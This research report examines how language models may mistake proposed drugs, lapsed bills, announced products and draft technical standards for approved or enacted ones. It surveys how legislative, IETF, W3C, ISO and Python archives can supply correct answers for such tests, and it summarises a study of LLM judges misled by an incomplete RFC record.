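Whoriskey's *The 'Miracle Drug' and the Peptide Craze Breaking the FDA* describes widespread injections of unapproved retatrutide and a growing number of hospitalizations linked to it. Czopek reports that one 79-year-old patient received the drug legally outside a trial, through a program usually reserved for people with life-threatening diseases. Many accurate accounts of people using retatrutide could lead a model to wrongly treat it as a drug that doctors can prescribe.

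"In one trial, people taking retatrutide lost 28% of their body weight" describes evidence without implying that the drug is approved. "Ask your doctor for a retatrutide prescription" implies approval, so it is a false enactment. The question "What dose of retatrutide will my doctor start me on?" contains a false presupposition, as does a question about the fines under SB 1047.

No published study appears to have scored chatbots on whether drugs are approved or still in trials, though some come close. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) asks models to predict whether researchers will begin trials on a new drug target, such as a protein, against a given disease in a given year, a step that comes long before any approval. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes an audit that included questions about stem cells but tested five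 chatbots for misinformation in general.

Chatbots have made at least one documented error about drug approval. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* tested chatbots that used uploaded treatment guidelines to answer questions from patients with rheumatic diseases. One answer stated that no JAK inhibitor was approved for ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis that affects the spine. Regulators had already approved one, but the guideline was out of date. The chatbot repeated the guideline accurately, so its answer was both stale and a missed enactment.

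### Outdated medical advice

Tests of medical knowledge more often concern guidelines, which tell doctors how to treat patients. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriftMedQA, a test based on 195 current recommendations on HIV and diabetes. For each one, the researchers wrote a contradictory version to stand in for outdated advice, for example by changing an age limit or a diagnostic threshold, or by replacing one treatment with another. A model then turned the recommendations into 4,290 short patient scenarios, half with current advice and half with the altered version.

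Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario. The overall score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of current advice that a model endorsed and the share of altered advice that it rejected. A model that endorsed everything would score 0.5.

Much of the difference between GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 72B and Ministral 8B was in how readily they endorsed advice, whether current or altered. GPT-4o had the best overall score, 0.65. It endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the altered advice. Qwen2.5 72B endorsed 92% of the current advice and rejected 27.8% of the altered advice. Ministral 8B rejected 80% of the altered advice, but its overall score was below 0.60, so it must have endorsed less than 40% of the current advice.

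The researchers also counted how often a model endorsed both contradictory versions in a pair, out of the pairs where it endorsed at least one. Even the most consistent model did so in 34% of these pairs.

Supplying the current recommendations didn't always help. It raised Llama 3 8B's rate of endorsing both versions from 45% to 70%. The rate fell to 26% when the researchers also trained the model to prefer the current version. But they trained it until it had memorized all 195 pairs, so the improvement might not carry over to new guidelines.

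DriftMedQA is about outdated guidance, not drug approval, and it only imitates such guidance. Its altered recommendations may never have appeared in a real guideline, so a model that endorsed one may have missed the change or agreed too easily, without having learned any old advice. All the models tested are several generations old.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) asks models to choose between up-to-date guidance, outdated guidance and other wrong answers. Every model did worse on more recent guidelines, and training cutoffs explain only part of the decline, according to the study. Another likely reason is that people have had less time to write about recent guidelines. The same problem would affect questions about recently approved drugs.

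### Announced products

None of the tests described so far covers announced products, so they don't measure how often models describe an unreleased product as available. Testing this would be harder than testing bills, because most products have no official record.

A legislature gives every bill a number and records what happens to it, but a company can announce a product under one name and sell it under another, postpone it, remove features, or stop mentioning it. Apple announced a wireless charging mat called AirPower in September 2017 and canceled it in March 2019 in a statement to journalists, but many products end without a statement.

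Lapsed products are especially hard to identify. A bill lapses on a date set by the legislature's calendar, but a product that is two years late may be either abandoned or still in development. "Not on sale as of December 1, 2026" is therefore easier to verify than "canceled".

A company may also release a product in stages, first to selected testers, then in one country, then everywhere. Two people could correctly give different answers on the same day about whether it is available, so a question needs to specify the place and the kind of customer.

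Regulators keep lists of approved medical devices and certified aircraft, but a company can win approval and never sell the product. Archived shop pages can show that a product was on sale on a certain date. They are less useful for showing that it wasn't, because the archive may have missed the page. A researcher would probably have to check each product by hand.

The wording of announcements could make mistakes more likely. Companies often describe a future product in the present tense, as in "the mat charges three devices at once", and mention the release date only once. The description may therefore contain no "would" to show that the product is not out yet, and a model that repeats it exactly could leave readers thinking the product is on sale.

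## Can legislative archives supply the right answers?

Bills, unlike announced products, leave an official record, so researchers testing models on the status of bills can take some of the ground truth (the answers that count as correct) directly from legislative archives. The archives are good at showing that a bill became law but much worse at showing that one is dead.

### What the US Congress records

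The US Government Publishing Office (GPO) publishes a status file for each bill and resolution in Congress since 2003. It updates the current Congress's files every four hours and older ones daily, according to its project page, *bill status*. Each file lists sponsors, committees, related bills and dated actions, then repeats the latest action at the end.

The file for S.J. Res. 5 does not record that the resolution lapsed. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on January 31, 2023, to overturn a District of Columbia law that lets noncitizens vote in local elections. It went to a committee the same day and got no further. The resolution lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, but in the version of the file that GPO updated on December 5, 2025, the latest action is still the referral. Bills lapse automatically when a Congress ends, so there is no action to record.

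The official summary in the same file could also mislead a model. It begins "This joint resolution nullifies the Local Resident Voting Rights Amendment Act of 2022", in the present tense, although the resolution failed to overturn that act. The only measure the summary describes as "enacted" is the act itself.

Successful bills are easier to find, because the Library of Congress gives many kinds of action a numerical code. Osborne (2021), in *Advanced Searches Using Legislative Action Codes on Congress.gov*, explains that 36000 stands for "Became public law" and 37000 for the president's signature. The first code is safer to use, because a program that looked only for signatures would miss bills that became law without one. Osborne searched for measures with 36000 but not 37000 and found 39 such laws since 1973.

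A code for failure is less conclusive, because a bill can fail a vote and pass later. H.R. 3479 did so in the 107th Congress, according to *Action Search Scope Notes*, an archived help page for Congress.gov. Some codes are also missing from the bulk files, as a researcher complained in a comment on Osborne's post. For example, the committee referral in the file for S.J. Res. 5 has no code.

A program can still work out most federal statuses if it combines the actions with the dates of each Congress. It should ignore everything after the as-of date and then use the first of these rules that fits:

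| What the record shows | Status |
|---|---|
| The code for becoming law | Enacted |
| A veto that Congress has not overridden | Rejected |
| Both chambers have passed the bill and the president has yet to act | Passed, awaiting signature |
| The Congress has ended | Lapsed |
| One chamber has passed the bill | Passed at one stage |
| None of these | Proposed |

The rules must check whether a bill was enacted before they check whether the Congress has ended. President Biden signed the Social Security Fairness Act on January 5, 2025, two days after the Congress that passed it had ended. A program that checked the dates first would have reported that the bill had lapsed. The rules also don't determine whether an enacted law is in force, because the codes don't show when a law takes effect.

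### States, the United Kingdom and the European Union

State records need more interpretation because each legislature has its own vocabulary. Open States, a project that collects state legislative data, sorts each state's actions into common types. Its *Categorization* list includes failure, withdrawal, veto and "became-law", which covers bills that become law because the governor does nothing. It has no type for a bill that dies when the session ends.

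The legislatures' own lists can have the same gap. According to the Wyoming Legislature's *Bill Status Report*, a bill that a committee never sends back to the chamber stays on the state's daily list as "Introduced and Referred to" that committee.

Commercial trackers add the missing label themselves. LexisNexis counts a bill as failed if the governor vetoed it or if it died during the session or when the legislature adjourned for good. Its label therefore merges rejected and lapsed bills, as GovBuddy's does. LexisNexis has a separate "carryover" label for states such as California, where a bill that hasn't passed by the end of the first year can continue in the second. A program that treated every adjournment as final would wrongly report that these bills had lapsed.

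In the UK, Parliament's Bills site tracks a bill as far as Royal Assent, the monarch's formal approval, and legislation.gov.uk publishes the resulting act. A bill that has not received Royal Assent by the end of the parliamentary session lapses unless Parliament agrees to carry it over.

Legislation.gov.uk is more useful than the American status files for checking whether a law is in force, because it marks provisions that have not yet taken effect as "prospective". Many UK acts leave the starting date to ministers. The Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter, is still on the statute book, but no government has brought it into force.

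The European Parliament's Legislative Observatory keeps a file on each EU legislative procedure, with its main events and the stage it has reached. One possible stage, "Procedure lapsed or withdrawn", combines two different outcomes. Withdrawal dates can also cause confusion. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, but it didn't formally do so until months later, so the answer to a question about the proposal's status that spring should be "still pending".

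"In force" also has a different meaning in EU law, where a law can be in force before its duties apply. The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its first prohibitions did not apply until February 2, 2025. Test writers should therefore ask whether a particular duty applies on a particular date, rather than whether the law is in force.

### GPS-Bench's collection of AI bills

GPS-Bench, a public dataset from August 2026, combines records from many legislatures. It contains the full text of 984 laws, bills and other measures on AI, 838 of them American. It also includes 398 analyses of these measures by lawyers, think tanks and others, because it tests whether models can work out what a measure requires and what it would do. It doesn't test models on status, but its documentation describes in unusual detail the difficulties of labeling status in these combined records.

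The collectors described the status of the measures in 71 different ways. GPS-Bench keeps those descriptions and adds several simpler fields:

| Field | What it records | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| status_class | The furthest stage the measure reached | Enacted, active, stalled, guidance, draft, other |
| status_text | Progress through an American legislature | Steps from introduced to effective, plus vetoed and failed |
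| outcome_reason_kind | The final outcome | Enacted, failed, vetoed, or blank |
| is_live | Whether the measure is law or could still become law | True or false |

Someone looking for pending bills would probably choose those with the status_class "active", but these include 220 federal bills that died when their Congress ended. They are still classed as active because status_class records only how far a bill got, and their last recorded action was an introduction or a referral to committee, as with S.J. Res. 5. A test that treated "active" as pending would mark a model wrong for correctly reporting that one of these bills was dead, and would mark a model right for giving an answer that was years out of date.

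The is_live field corrects this, but it puts laws and pending bills in the same group. A researcher has to combine the two fields:

| status_class | is_live | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | True | Law |
| Active | True | Pending |
| Active | False | Dead |

"Dead" still covers several outcomes. The 240 measures that GPS-Bench counts as no longer live include the 220 federal bills, two vetoed American bills, six state measures and ten UK measures that fell at the end of a session. The other two are the EU's AI Liability Directive and Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed when the parliament considering it ended. A test built from this collection would have plenty of lapsed bills but hardly any vetoed ones like SB 1047.

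The is_live field also has some questionable values. It defaults to true, and all 44 Chinese measures count as live, including nine drafts and another six that the dataset labels "not an instrument". GPS-Bench is supposed to exclude "spent" drafts, so either all nine drafts are still open or the field is wrong for some of them. GPS-Bench also counts three live EU measures overall, but four in its group of live measures with at least two analyses. The extra one is presumably the withdrawn directive.

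For 110 federal bills, the dataset also gives a code for a version of the bill's text, such as "ih" or "rs", instead of a status. GPO's *Congressional Bills* defines IH as the text a member introduced in the House and RS as the text a Senate committee reported. GPS-Bench classes these bills as active, on the grounds that the codes refer to stages before passage and so can't mean "enacted".

That reasoning is weak, because a House bill that becomes law has an introduced version too. The code may show only which version someone downloaded. GPS-Bench does warn users to read "active" on a federal bill as "not shown to be law", which is the most that these codes can support. A bill could also be mistaken for law when it isn't. ENR marks the enrolled version, the final text that both chambers have passed, but the president can still veto it.

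A program that carelessly searches for "Wyoming 91" and "AI" could match the wrong record, because two measures from the state's 2026 session fit. Chapter 91 of the 2026 laws creates crimes involving AI-generated sexual images and AI systems designed to promote self-harm. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Protecting kids from deepfakes and exploitative images* (2026) shows that it began as House Bill 102. House Bill 91, a different measure, would have stopped government bodies from using AI to give people social scores. It failed, and GPS-Bench includes it as a negative example.

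The failed bill, the Wyoming Legislature's *Ban on government social scoring with AI* (2026), ends with "This act is effective July 1, 2026." Chapter 91 did take effect that day. As with SB 1047 and SB 53, the wording doesn't show which of the two became law.

The records also differ on how House Bill 91 failed. GPS-Bench lists it as having failed in committee, but BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracker, lists the last action as "Did not consider for COW", on February 23. COW is the Committee of the Whole, in which all members of the House debate a bill, normally after a smaller committee has sent it forward. If the tracker is right, the bill probably got out of committee and then ran out of time, which would make it lapsed rather than rejected. A test that distinguishes between the two would need the official history.

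### How often bills become law

The share of bills that become law depends heavily on which bills someone counts.

| Population | Share enacted |
|---|---|
| Bills and joint resolutions in the 118th Congress (2023–24) | Under 2% (274 of more than 16,000) |
| Federal AI bills, 2017 to August 2025 | 2% (3 of 150) |
| State AI bills, 2024 | 13% (90 of 694) |
| State AI bills, 2025 | About 12% (145 of roughly 1,200) |
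| American measures in GPS-Bench | 19% (163 of 838) |
| Legally binding documents in AGORA | 43% |

The count of federal AI bills comes from Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, who collected the bills from Congress.gov. In the abstract of *From Proposals to Enactment*, they report that 4.23% of these bills reached "any terminal outcome", compared with 6.25% of all bills.

The published figure of 4.23% doesn't match the researchers' own chart. They count a bill as having reached an outcome only if it passed or Congress declined it. The chart shows three bills that passed and one that Congress declined, which is 2.7% of 150. The 4.23% would fit 6 of 142, so it may come from an earlier version of the data.

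The definition also leaves out lapsed bills. All the bills introduced from 2017 to 2024 belonged to Congresses that had ended by the time of the study, so any that hadn't become law had died. That is an outcome in the ordinary sense, even if the last entry in the record was a referral to committee. The 4.23% therefore doesn't mean the other AI bills were still pending.

State bills pass more often. The 2024 figure comes from MultiState, and the 2025 figure is an estimate that GPS-Bench's documentation takes from outside trackers. *Describing the Data* reports that, across all subjects, about a quarter of state bills pass when one party controls the legislature, and nearly 90% fail when the parties split control.

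The last two rows of the table show what two collections contain, so they don't estimate a typical bill's chance of enactment. GPS-Bench includes most of the state AI laws enacted in 2025 but only a small share of the bills introduced that year. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes an archive of laws, bills and other documents on AI, which held more than 330 at launch and has since grown to about 1,000. MIT found that 43% of AGORA's legally binding documents were enacted and 46% were defunct, which leaves about 11% still proposed.

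MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns that AGORA is mostly American government documents, the majority of them federal. It also says that a language model assessed each document's legislative status. A test of whether language models get status wrong can't use a language model's unchecked labels as its correct answers, though the labels may well be accurate.

These differences matter when choosing test questions. A random sample of 200 federal bills would contain about three or four laws, far too few to measure how often a model fails to recognize that a bill became law.

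### When the bill's history isn't enough

Congress often enacts the text of one bill by putting it into another. H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, never became law under its own number, but Congress enacted a version of it as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. A model should therefore answer no to "Did H.R. 6216 become law?" and yes to "Is the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act law?"

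The practice also occurs with bills outside defense. According to GPO's guide to bill versions, the Senate inserted the text of S. 1173, from the 105th Congress, into a related House bill and passed that bill.

Some archives help to trace these moves. GPO's status files list related bills, including identical ones. The New York State Senate's *Bills and Resolutions API*, the documentation for its data service, describes a similar field. These links are more useful for finding copies of a whole bill than for finding a few paragraphs in a huge defense act. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA* partly avoids this problem by offering the AI provisions of recent defense acts as separate collections.

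The problem can also affect AI tools that look up a bill's status. Loffredo and Yun (2025), in *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions*, built CongressRA, an agent for researching Congress. To check whether a bill became law, CongressRA calls the function get_bill_status(), which looks up the bill in a database by Congress, type and number, rather than relying on the model's memory.

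Loffredo and Yun used the agent to estimate how many major issues Congress had failed to address. For 2019 and 2020, it picked ten issues from articles in *The New York Times*, found related bills and checked whether each had become law. Six issues had at least one enacted bill. The researchers reviewed the results by hand and had to remove bills that weren't really about the issue.

The demonstration didn't measure how accurately the agent reported status, but looking a bill up should be much more reliable than remembering it. A lookup still gives only the status of the bill with that number. For example, it would show that H.R. 6216, a bill from those same two years, wasn't enacted. The agent would also have to check the defense act to learn that the program exists in law.

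Delayed commencement is simpler when the law gives a date. Wyoming's governor signed Chapter 91 on March 7, 2026, according to the Wyoming Legislature's official history, *Protecting kids from deepfakes and exploitative images* (2026). The law took effect on July 1, so for almost four months it was enacted but not in force. A program can usually extract a date like this, but not when commencement depends on funding, as with California's CalCompute, or on a minister's decision, as with the Easter Act.

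Mixing up the two dates causes errors in the other direction. GPS-Bench gives a future starting date but no signing date for two Georgia measures. A program that took the starting date as the date of enactment would treat a signed law as a proposal.

A court can block a law without changing its text or adding anything to the bill's history. On October 2, 2024, a judge blocked nearly all of AB 2839, California's law on political deepfakes, but left in place a disclosure rule for audio recordings. The legislature's records still correctly showed that the bill had become law. A researcher would have had to read the judge's order to say which duties applied the next day. For a later date, they would also have to check for further rulings.

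Laws can also expire. Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act gave the FBI broad powers to obtain business records for national security investigations. Those powers expired on March 15, 2020, because Congress hadn't renewed them, but the FBI could still use them in investigations that had already begun. A model that now describes the expired powers as current would be giving outdated information.

Legislatures can change or remove a law's expiry date, so a program can't rely on the original one. A list of Wyoming's 2026 legislation from KOWB (2026), a local radio station, includes a measure called "Wyoming Indian Child Welfare Act sunset repeal". A sunset is a date on which a law expires unless the legislature acts. A database that kept the old date after such a repeal would wrongly show the law as expired once that date passed.

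### Which answers need a lawyer

A program can label most federal bills as enacted, vetoed or lapsed if it has the date each Congress ended. The same approach should work for a state once someone has entered its session dates and its rules on carrying bills over. A person should still check a sample of the labels, especially those for bills from the last days of a session and for measures whose bill and chapter numbers are easy to confuse.

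Determining whether a law is in force is harder to automate. When the act states a fixed starting date, a program can suggest an answer, and a careful reader without legal training can usually confirm it. A lawyer should decide cases that involve partial court orders, expired powers with exceptions, or duties that depend on another official's decision. The lawyer's answer should address a specific duty and date, since "partly in force" would be correct for many laws and give a grader very little information.

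A test of false enactment can avoid much of this work, because its main cases are bills that never became law. Its questions can be about whether a governor signed a bill instead of whether every section is in force. But someone must check whether the text of each failed bill became law through another bill. Otherwise the test could penalize a model for correctly describing the rule as enacted. Software can compare the failed bill with later laws and flag similar passages. Where the wording has changed, a lawyer may have to decide whether the enacted provision is the same rule.

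## Can standards archives supply the right answers?

A technical standard describes how products or systems should work, usually so that those from different makers are compatible. The organizations that write standards keep public archives, and some of these hold the drafts and rejected proposals that a test of false enactment would need. The archives need careful reading, because a published document isn't always a standard and people often use a standard long before the organization formally adopts it.

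### How an internet standard comes about

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) develops standards for how computers exchange data over the internet, including email. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996) sets out its procedure. An author first posts an Internet-Draft, which has no formal status. If the draft is meant to become a standard, it must stay posted for at least two weeks before a working group or an individual recommends it to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards. The IESG asks the whole IETF community for final comments and then decides. If it approves the draft, the text becomes a numbered document called a Request for Comments (RFC).

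Not every RFC is a standard. The main labels are:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Proposed Standard | A standard at the first level |
| Draft Standard | A standard at a middle level that the IETF abolished in 2011, though some RFCs keep the label |
| Internet Standard | A standard with wide and successful use |
| Best Current Practice | Approved guidance, including the IETF's own procedures |
| Experimental | A specification from research or development work |
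| Informational | A document that the IETF community may not agree with |
| Historic | A specification that is obsolete |

The first two names are misleading. The IESG has already approved every Proposed Standard, and *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) reported that most never move up to a higher level. If a model describes a Proposed Standard as awaiting adoption, that is a missed enactment. A program that labeled documents by searching the archive for the word "proposed" would put the same mistake into the ground truth.

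The opposite mistake, treating an RFC as a standard when it isn't one, has a longer history. In *Not All RFCs are Standards*, Huitema, Postel and Crocker (1995) complained that many people took publication as an RFC for official recognition. Writers sometimes cited an RFC without giving its status, so a customer could believe that a product followed an internet standard when it followed an informational document. Some RFCs describe specifications that didn't win enough support to become standards. Calling one of these a standard is a false enactment, even though it was published as an RFC.

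Titles don't reliably show a document's status either. RFC 1149, "A Standard for the Transmission of IP Datagrams on Avian Carriers", is an April Fools' joke from 1990 about sending data by pigeon, and its official status is Experimental.

### Reading the IETF's records

Bradner's rules require the IETF to remove an Internet-Draft from its directory if nobody has changed it for six months and the IESG hasn't recommended it for publication. Carpenter (2026), in *Some Anachronisms in IETF Standards Process Documents*, points out that the IETF stopped doing this long ago. It now keeps old drafts in a public archive, and people routinely cite drafts despite a rule against it. A model's training data or search results can therefore include the full text of an abandoned draft.

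A draft's own wording may not show that it is still a proposal. Rich Salz and Scott Bradner are writing *The Internet Standards Process* to replace RFC 2026, Bradner's 1996 procedure. The abstract of the January 2026 version (Salz and Bradner, 2026) contains the words "This document obsoletes RFC 2026", and only the formal header adds "if approved". The text was still an Internet-Draft in June, when they posted a later version with the same claim in its abstract. A model that saw only the abstract would probably report that RFC 2026 was no longer in force.

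The Datatracker, the IETF's public database of drafts and RFCs, records status separately from the text, but the same label can cover different outcomes. Carpenter's *RFC 2026 in practice* (2008) and Salz and Bradner's *The Internet Standards Process* (2025), an earlier form of their current draft, are both labelled "Expired & archived". Carpenter's draft lapsed, but a working group adopted Salz and Bradner's text and continued it under another name. A program has to check the "Replaced by" field to tell the two cases apart. The archive is also a poor source of clear rejections, because drafts usually just expire whether they met strong opposition or their authors lost interest.

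In the records for published RFCs, a later document that "obsoletes" an RFC replaces it, while one that "updates" an RFC changes or adds to it and leaves it in force. The status label alone doesn't show whether an RFC is current. RFC 2821, the 2001 standard for sending email, is still labeled Proposed Standard, although RFC 5321 replaced it in 2008. A program should therefore check for a replacement before relying on the status label.

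An RFC can also be in force and partly out of date. Bradner's 1996 text, RFC 2026, describes three levels of standard and advises against using Proposed Standards where a disruption would matter. Housley and colleagues later reduced the levels to two, and according to the RFC Editor's abstracts, RFC 7127 then replaced the description of Proposed Standards. Both changes were updates, so RFC 2026 remained in force. A model that quoted its three levels as the current system would still be wrong, and the list of updates wouldn't identify the passages that had changed.

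Questions about a standard's status on a past date are harder to answer. The IESG can promote a Proposed Standard to Internet Standard without issuing a new RFC, so the promotion doesn't appear in the text. The record for Huitema and colleagues' memo has one field for the status at publication and another for the current status, but neither gives the date of a change. The Datatracker keeps dated histories, but they have gaps. The history page for IETF's *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (2011) dates its publication to October 10, 2011, but has no record before December 12, 2023 of which RFCs belonged to BCP 9, the set of documents that defines the standards process. Someone writing a question about that set as of 2020 would need an older copy of the index.

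### The W3C, ISO and Python

Other standards bodies label similar stages differently. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for web pages, documents go from Working Draft to Candidate Recommendation to Recommendation. A Recommendation is the finished standard, even though the name sounds like advice. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives each project a numerical stage code that rises from 00 to 95.

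Developers of the programming language Python propose changes to the language, or to the way people develop it, in documents called Python Enhancement Proposals, or PEPs. An elected Steering Council accepts or rejects each PEP.

| Status | IETF | W3C | ISO | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Active Internet-Draft | Working Draft, Candidate Recommendation | Stages 10 to 50 | Draft |
| Rejected | Usually no separate label | No separate label | 10.98, for a new project | Rejected |
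| Lapsed or dropped | Expired Internet-Draft | Discontinued Draft | 20.98 to 50.98 | Withdrawn, or Deferred if work may resume |
| Adopted | RFC with a standards label | Recommendation | 60.60 | Accepted, then Final |
| Superseded | "Obsoleted by" another RFC | Superseded Recommendation | 95.99 | Superseded |

ISO uses code 95.99 for every standard it withdraws, so the code alone doesn't show whether a new standard replaced the old one.

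Python has the most useful record of rejections. Warsaw, Hylton and colleagues (2000), in *PEP Purpose and Guidelines*, explain that a rejected proposal should stay on record even if it turned out to be a bad idea. Python Enhancement Proposals' *PEPs API* describes a public data file that lists every published PEP with one of nine statuses, including separate ones for "Rejected", "Withdrawn" and "Deferred". A researcher could take failed proposals directly from this file, whereas with federal bills they would have to work out from a calendar which ones had died.

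The file's Python version field can mislead, because it may give the release a change was planned for rather than the one that introduced it. The main index, Python Enhancement Proposals (2000), shows version 3.14 beside PEP 748, a plan for a common interface to encryption software, and lists the plan as still under consideration. Python 3.14 came out on October 7, 2025, so a program that compared the version with the release date would label this open proposal as enacted.

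"Final" means developers finished the change, not that it is still part of Python. The index lists PEP 214, which extended the "print" statement, as finished in version 2.0, but Python 3 removed that statement in 2008. Warsaw and colleagues treat a PEP as a historical document once the decision is made and refer readers to the language's documentation for current behavior.

A rejected PEP can also resemble something Python later adopted. PEP 212 proposed a way to count the steps of a loop, and the developers rejected it. PEP 279 met the same need with a function called enumerate(), which appeared in Python 2.3. "Did Python adopt PEP 212?" and "Can Python count the steps of a loop?" therefore have different answers. The same problem arises when a bill fails but Congress passes its text as part of another bill.

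Each PEP's entry in the data file gives its current status. To find its status on an earlier date, a researcher can check the proposal's revision history or an old copy of the index. A July 2001 copy of Warsaw's *Index of Python Enhancement Proposals* already lists PEP 204, a shorthand for ranges of numbers, among the "Deferred, Abandoned, and Rejected" proposals.

### Standards in use before adoption

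Standards are often used before they are formally adopted, whereas a bill normally binds nobody until the legislature adopts it. Standards bodies encourage this early use. The IETF requires at least two independent implementations in wide use before it names a specification an Internet Standard, and the W3C asks developers to try out a Candidate Recommendation before it becomes final.

Major web browsers supported HTTP/3, the latest version of the web's basic protocol, for more than a year before the IETF published it as RFC 9114 in June 2022. If a model concluded from an accurate 2021 article about browsers using HTTP/3 that the protocol was already a published standard, it would be making a false enactment.

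Sometimes software includes a feature whose proposal is never formally adopted. Browsers offered a "Do Not Track" setting for years, but the W3C group working on it closed in 2019 without producing a Recommendation. Since version 3.13, Python has included an optional, experimental JIT compiler, which speeds up programs by translating parts of them into machine code as they run. Python's proposal index still lists PEP 744, which describes the compiler, as under consideration, along with a later proposal to make it a supported feature. Python can also release a change provisionally and reject the proposal afterwards.

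Conversely, a standard can be adopted but never used, because the IETF doesn't usually require anyone to have built a Proposed Standard before approving it. A test therefore has to ask separately whether something is a standard and whether it can be used. Evidence that people use something can't serve as ground truth for adoption, just as reports of patients injecting retatrutide don't show that the FDA has approved it.

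### A test built from the RFC index

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (November 2026) is the only study that has turned a standards archive into a test closely related to status. It examines whether LLM judges, which are language models that check another model's answers, notice when an answer cites a replaced document, and what they do when the official record doesn't mention the replacement.

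They drew 48 replacements at random from the RFC index, using only cases in which exactly one current RFC had replaced the older one. Every question was about which document specified something as of a given date, and every answer cited one RFC. The items were of four types, illustrated here with the email standard, which was among the 48, and a protocol for internet routers.

| Item | Answer for the judge to check | Correct? |
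|---|---|---|
| Fault | As of October 2026, RFC 2821 specifies the email protocol | No, RFC 5321 replaced it |
| Control | As of October 2026, RFC 5321 specifies it | Yes |
| Date control | As of January 2005, RFC 2821 specifies it | Yes, the replacement didn't exist yet |
| Decoy | As of October 2026, RFC 6810 specifies the router protocol | Yes, RFC 8210 updates it without replacing it |

The correct answers reveal when a judge is using a shortcut. A judge that objects to every old document will catch all the faults but fail the date controls. One that objects whenever a newer document exists on the same subject will fail the decoys.

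The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 4 26B, a smaller open-weight model. The researchers showed them the titles, dates and abstracts of both RFCs, after removing any sentence about the replacement. In most conditions the judges also saw one line from a record giving the cited document's status. A judge had to choose a reason for each objection, and the researchers counted a fault as caught only if the judge's reason was that a later document had replaced the cited one.

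With a correct record, Gemma caught 47 of the 48 faults and the other three judges caught all 48. This is a weak test of a judge, because a program could have caught every fault by looking up the RFC in the same record, without a language model.

The researchers then removed half the replacements from the record, so that it wrongly listed 24 replaced documents as in force. They presented this incomplete record in several ways. The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

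| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In nearly all the misses, the judge approved the answer without objection. The wording "no replacement recorded" was true of the record, but judges who saw it still did worse than they had with no record.

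A second random choice of 24 missing replacements gave similar results. Gemini fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5 from 24 to 10, Claude from 19 to 12 and Gemma from 17 to 0. Half of these replacements were also in the first set, so this is only partly new evidence. The size of the drop can depend heavily on which replacements are missing. In a pilot with a different set, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 faults it had caught from the texts. The study is good evidence that a gap in the record can mislead these judges, but it is not a good basis for ranking them.

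### Warnings and false alarms

Telling the judges that the record was incomplete, or labeling it an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude. Claude had fewer to recover, and its improvement was not quite statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Gemma recovered few of its lost catches.

The warning also led judges to raise more false objections. The next table gives the number of decoys, out of 48, in which a judge wrongly objected that the cited document was out of date.

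| Judge | Texts only | Record presented as reliable | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record was correct for every decoy, so weighing it against the texts should not have led a judge to new objections. Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude seem to have gone back to relying on the texts instead of combining them with the record.

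When the judges relied on the texts, they mostly went by whether two documents looked alike. With no record, they wrongly flagged a decoy only when the two RFCs had nearly identical titles. When a replacement had a different title from the original, GPT-5.5 caught 13 of 15 faults, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. Similarity is a reasonable clue in this archive because an RFC that replaces another often repeats its title and much of its abstract. It would be a worse clue for laws, because a bill that died and a law that passed the next year can also look alike, as SB 1047 and SB 53 do.

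The judges also had reason to trust the record. The prompt called it an "amendment record lookup" and, without the warning, didn't indicate that anything was missing. It is more worrying that most judges rarely reported the conflict even when they had a way to do so. In a later experiment, the list of reasons they could choose from included "the record conflicts with the evidence". Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 faults, Gemma for 3, GPT-5.5 for 2 and Claude for none.

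Explicit information worked much better, as it did when Ahmed and colleagues tested models on outdated guidance. In the pilot, which used 24 of the replacements, the researchers sometimes left in the newer document's notice that it replaced the older one. When the notice was included, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught every fault and never wrongly objected to a date control.

The date controls were also useful in the pilot, where they showed that Qwen 2.5 32B was rejecting old documents almost regardless of the question. It caught 42 of 48 faults from the texts, about as many as the best judges, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on their date. After the researchers added two worked examples to its prompt, these false alarms fell to 5.

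Scoring objections by their reason also mattered, because counting every objection would have made Gemini look far worse at judging status than it was. With no record, Gemini objected to 22 of the 48 controls, which cited the current RFC, but none of those objections concerned whether the document was current.

### Using an archive as an aid and as an answer key

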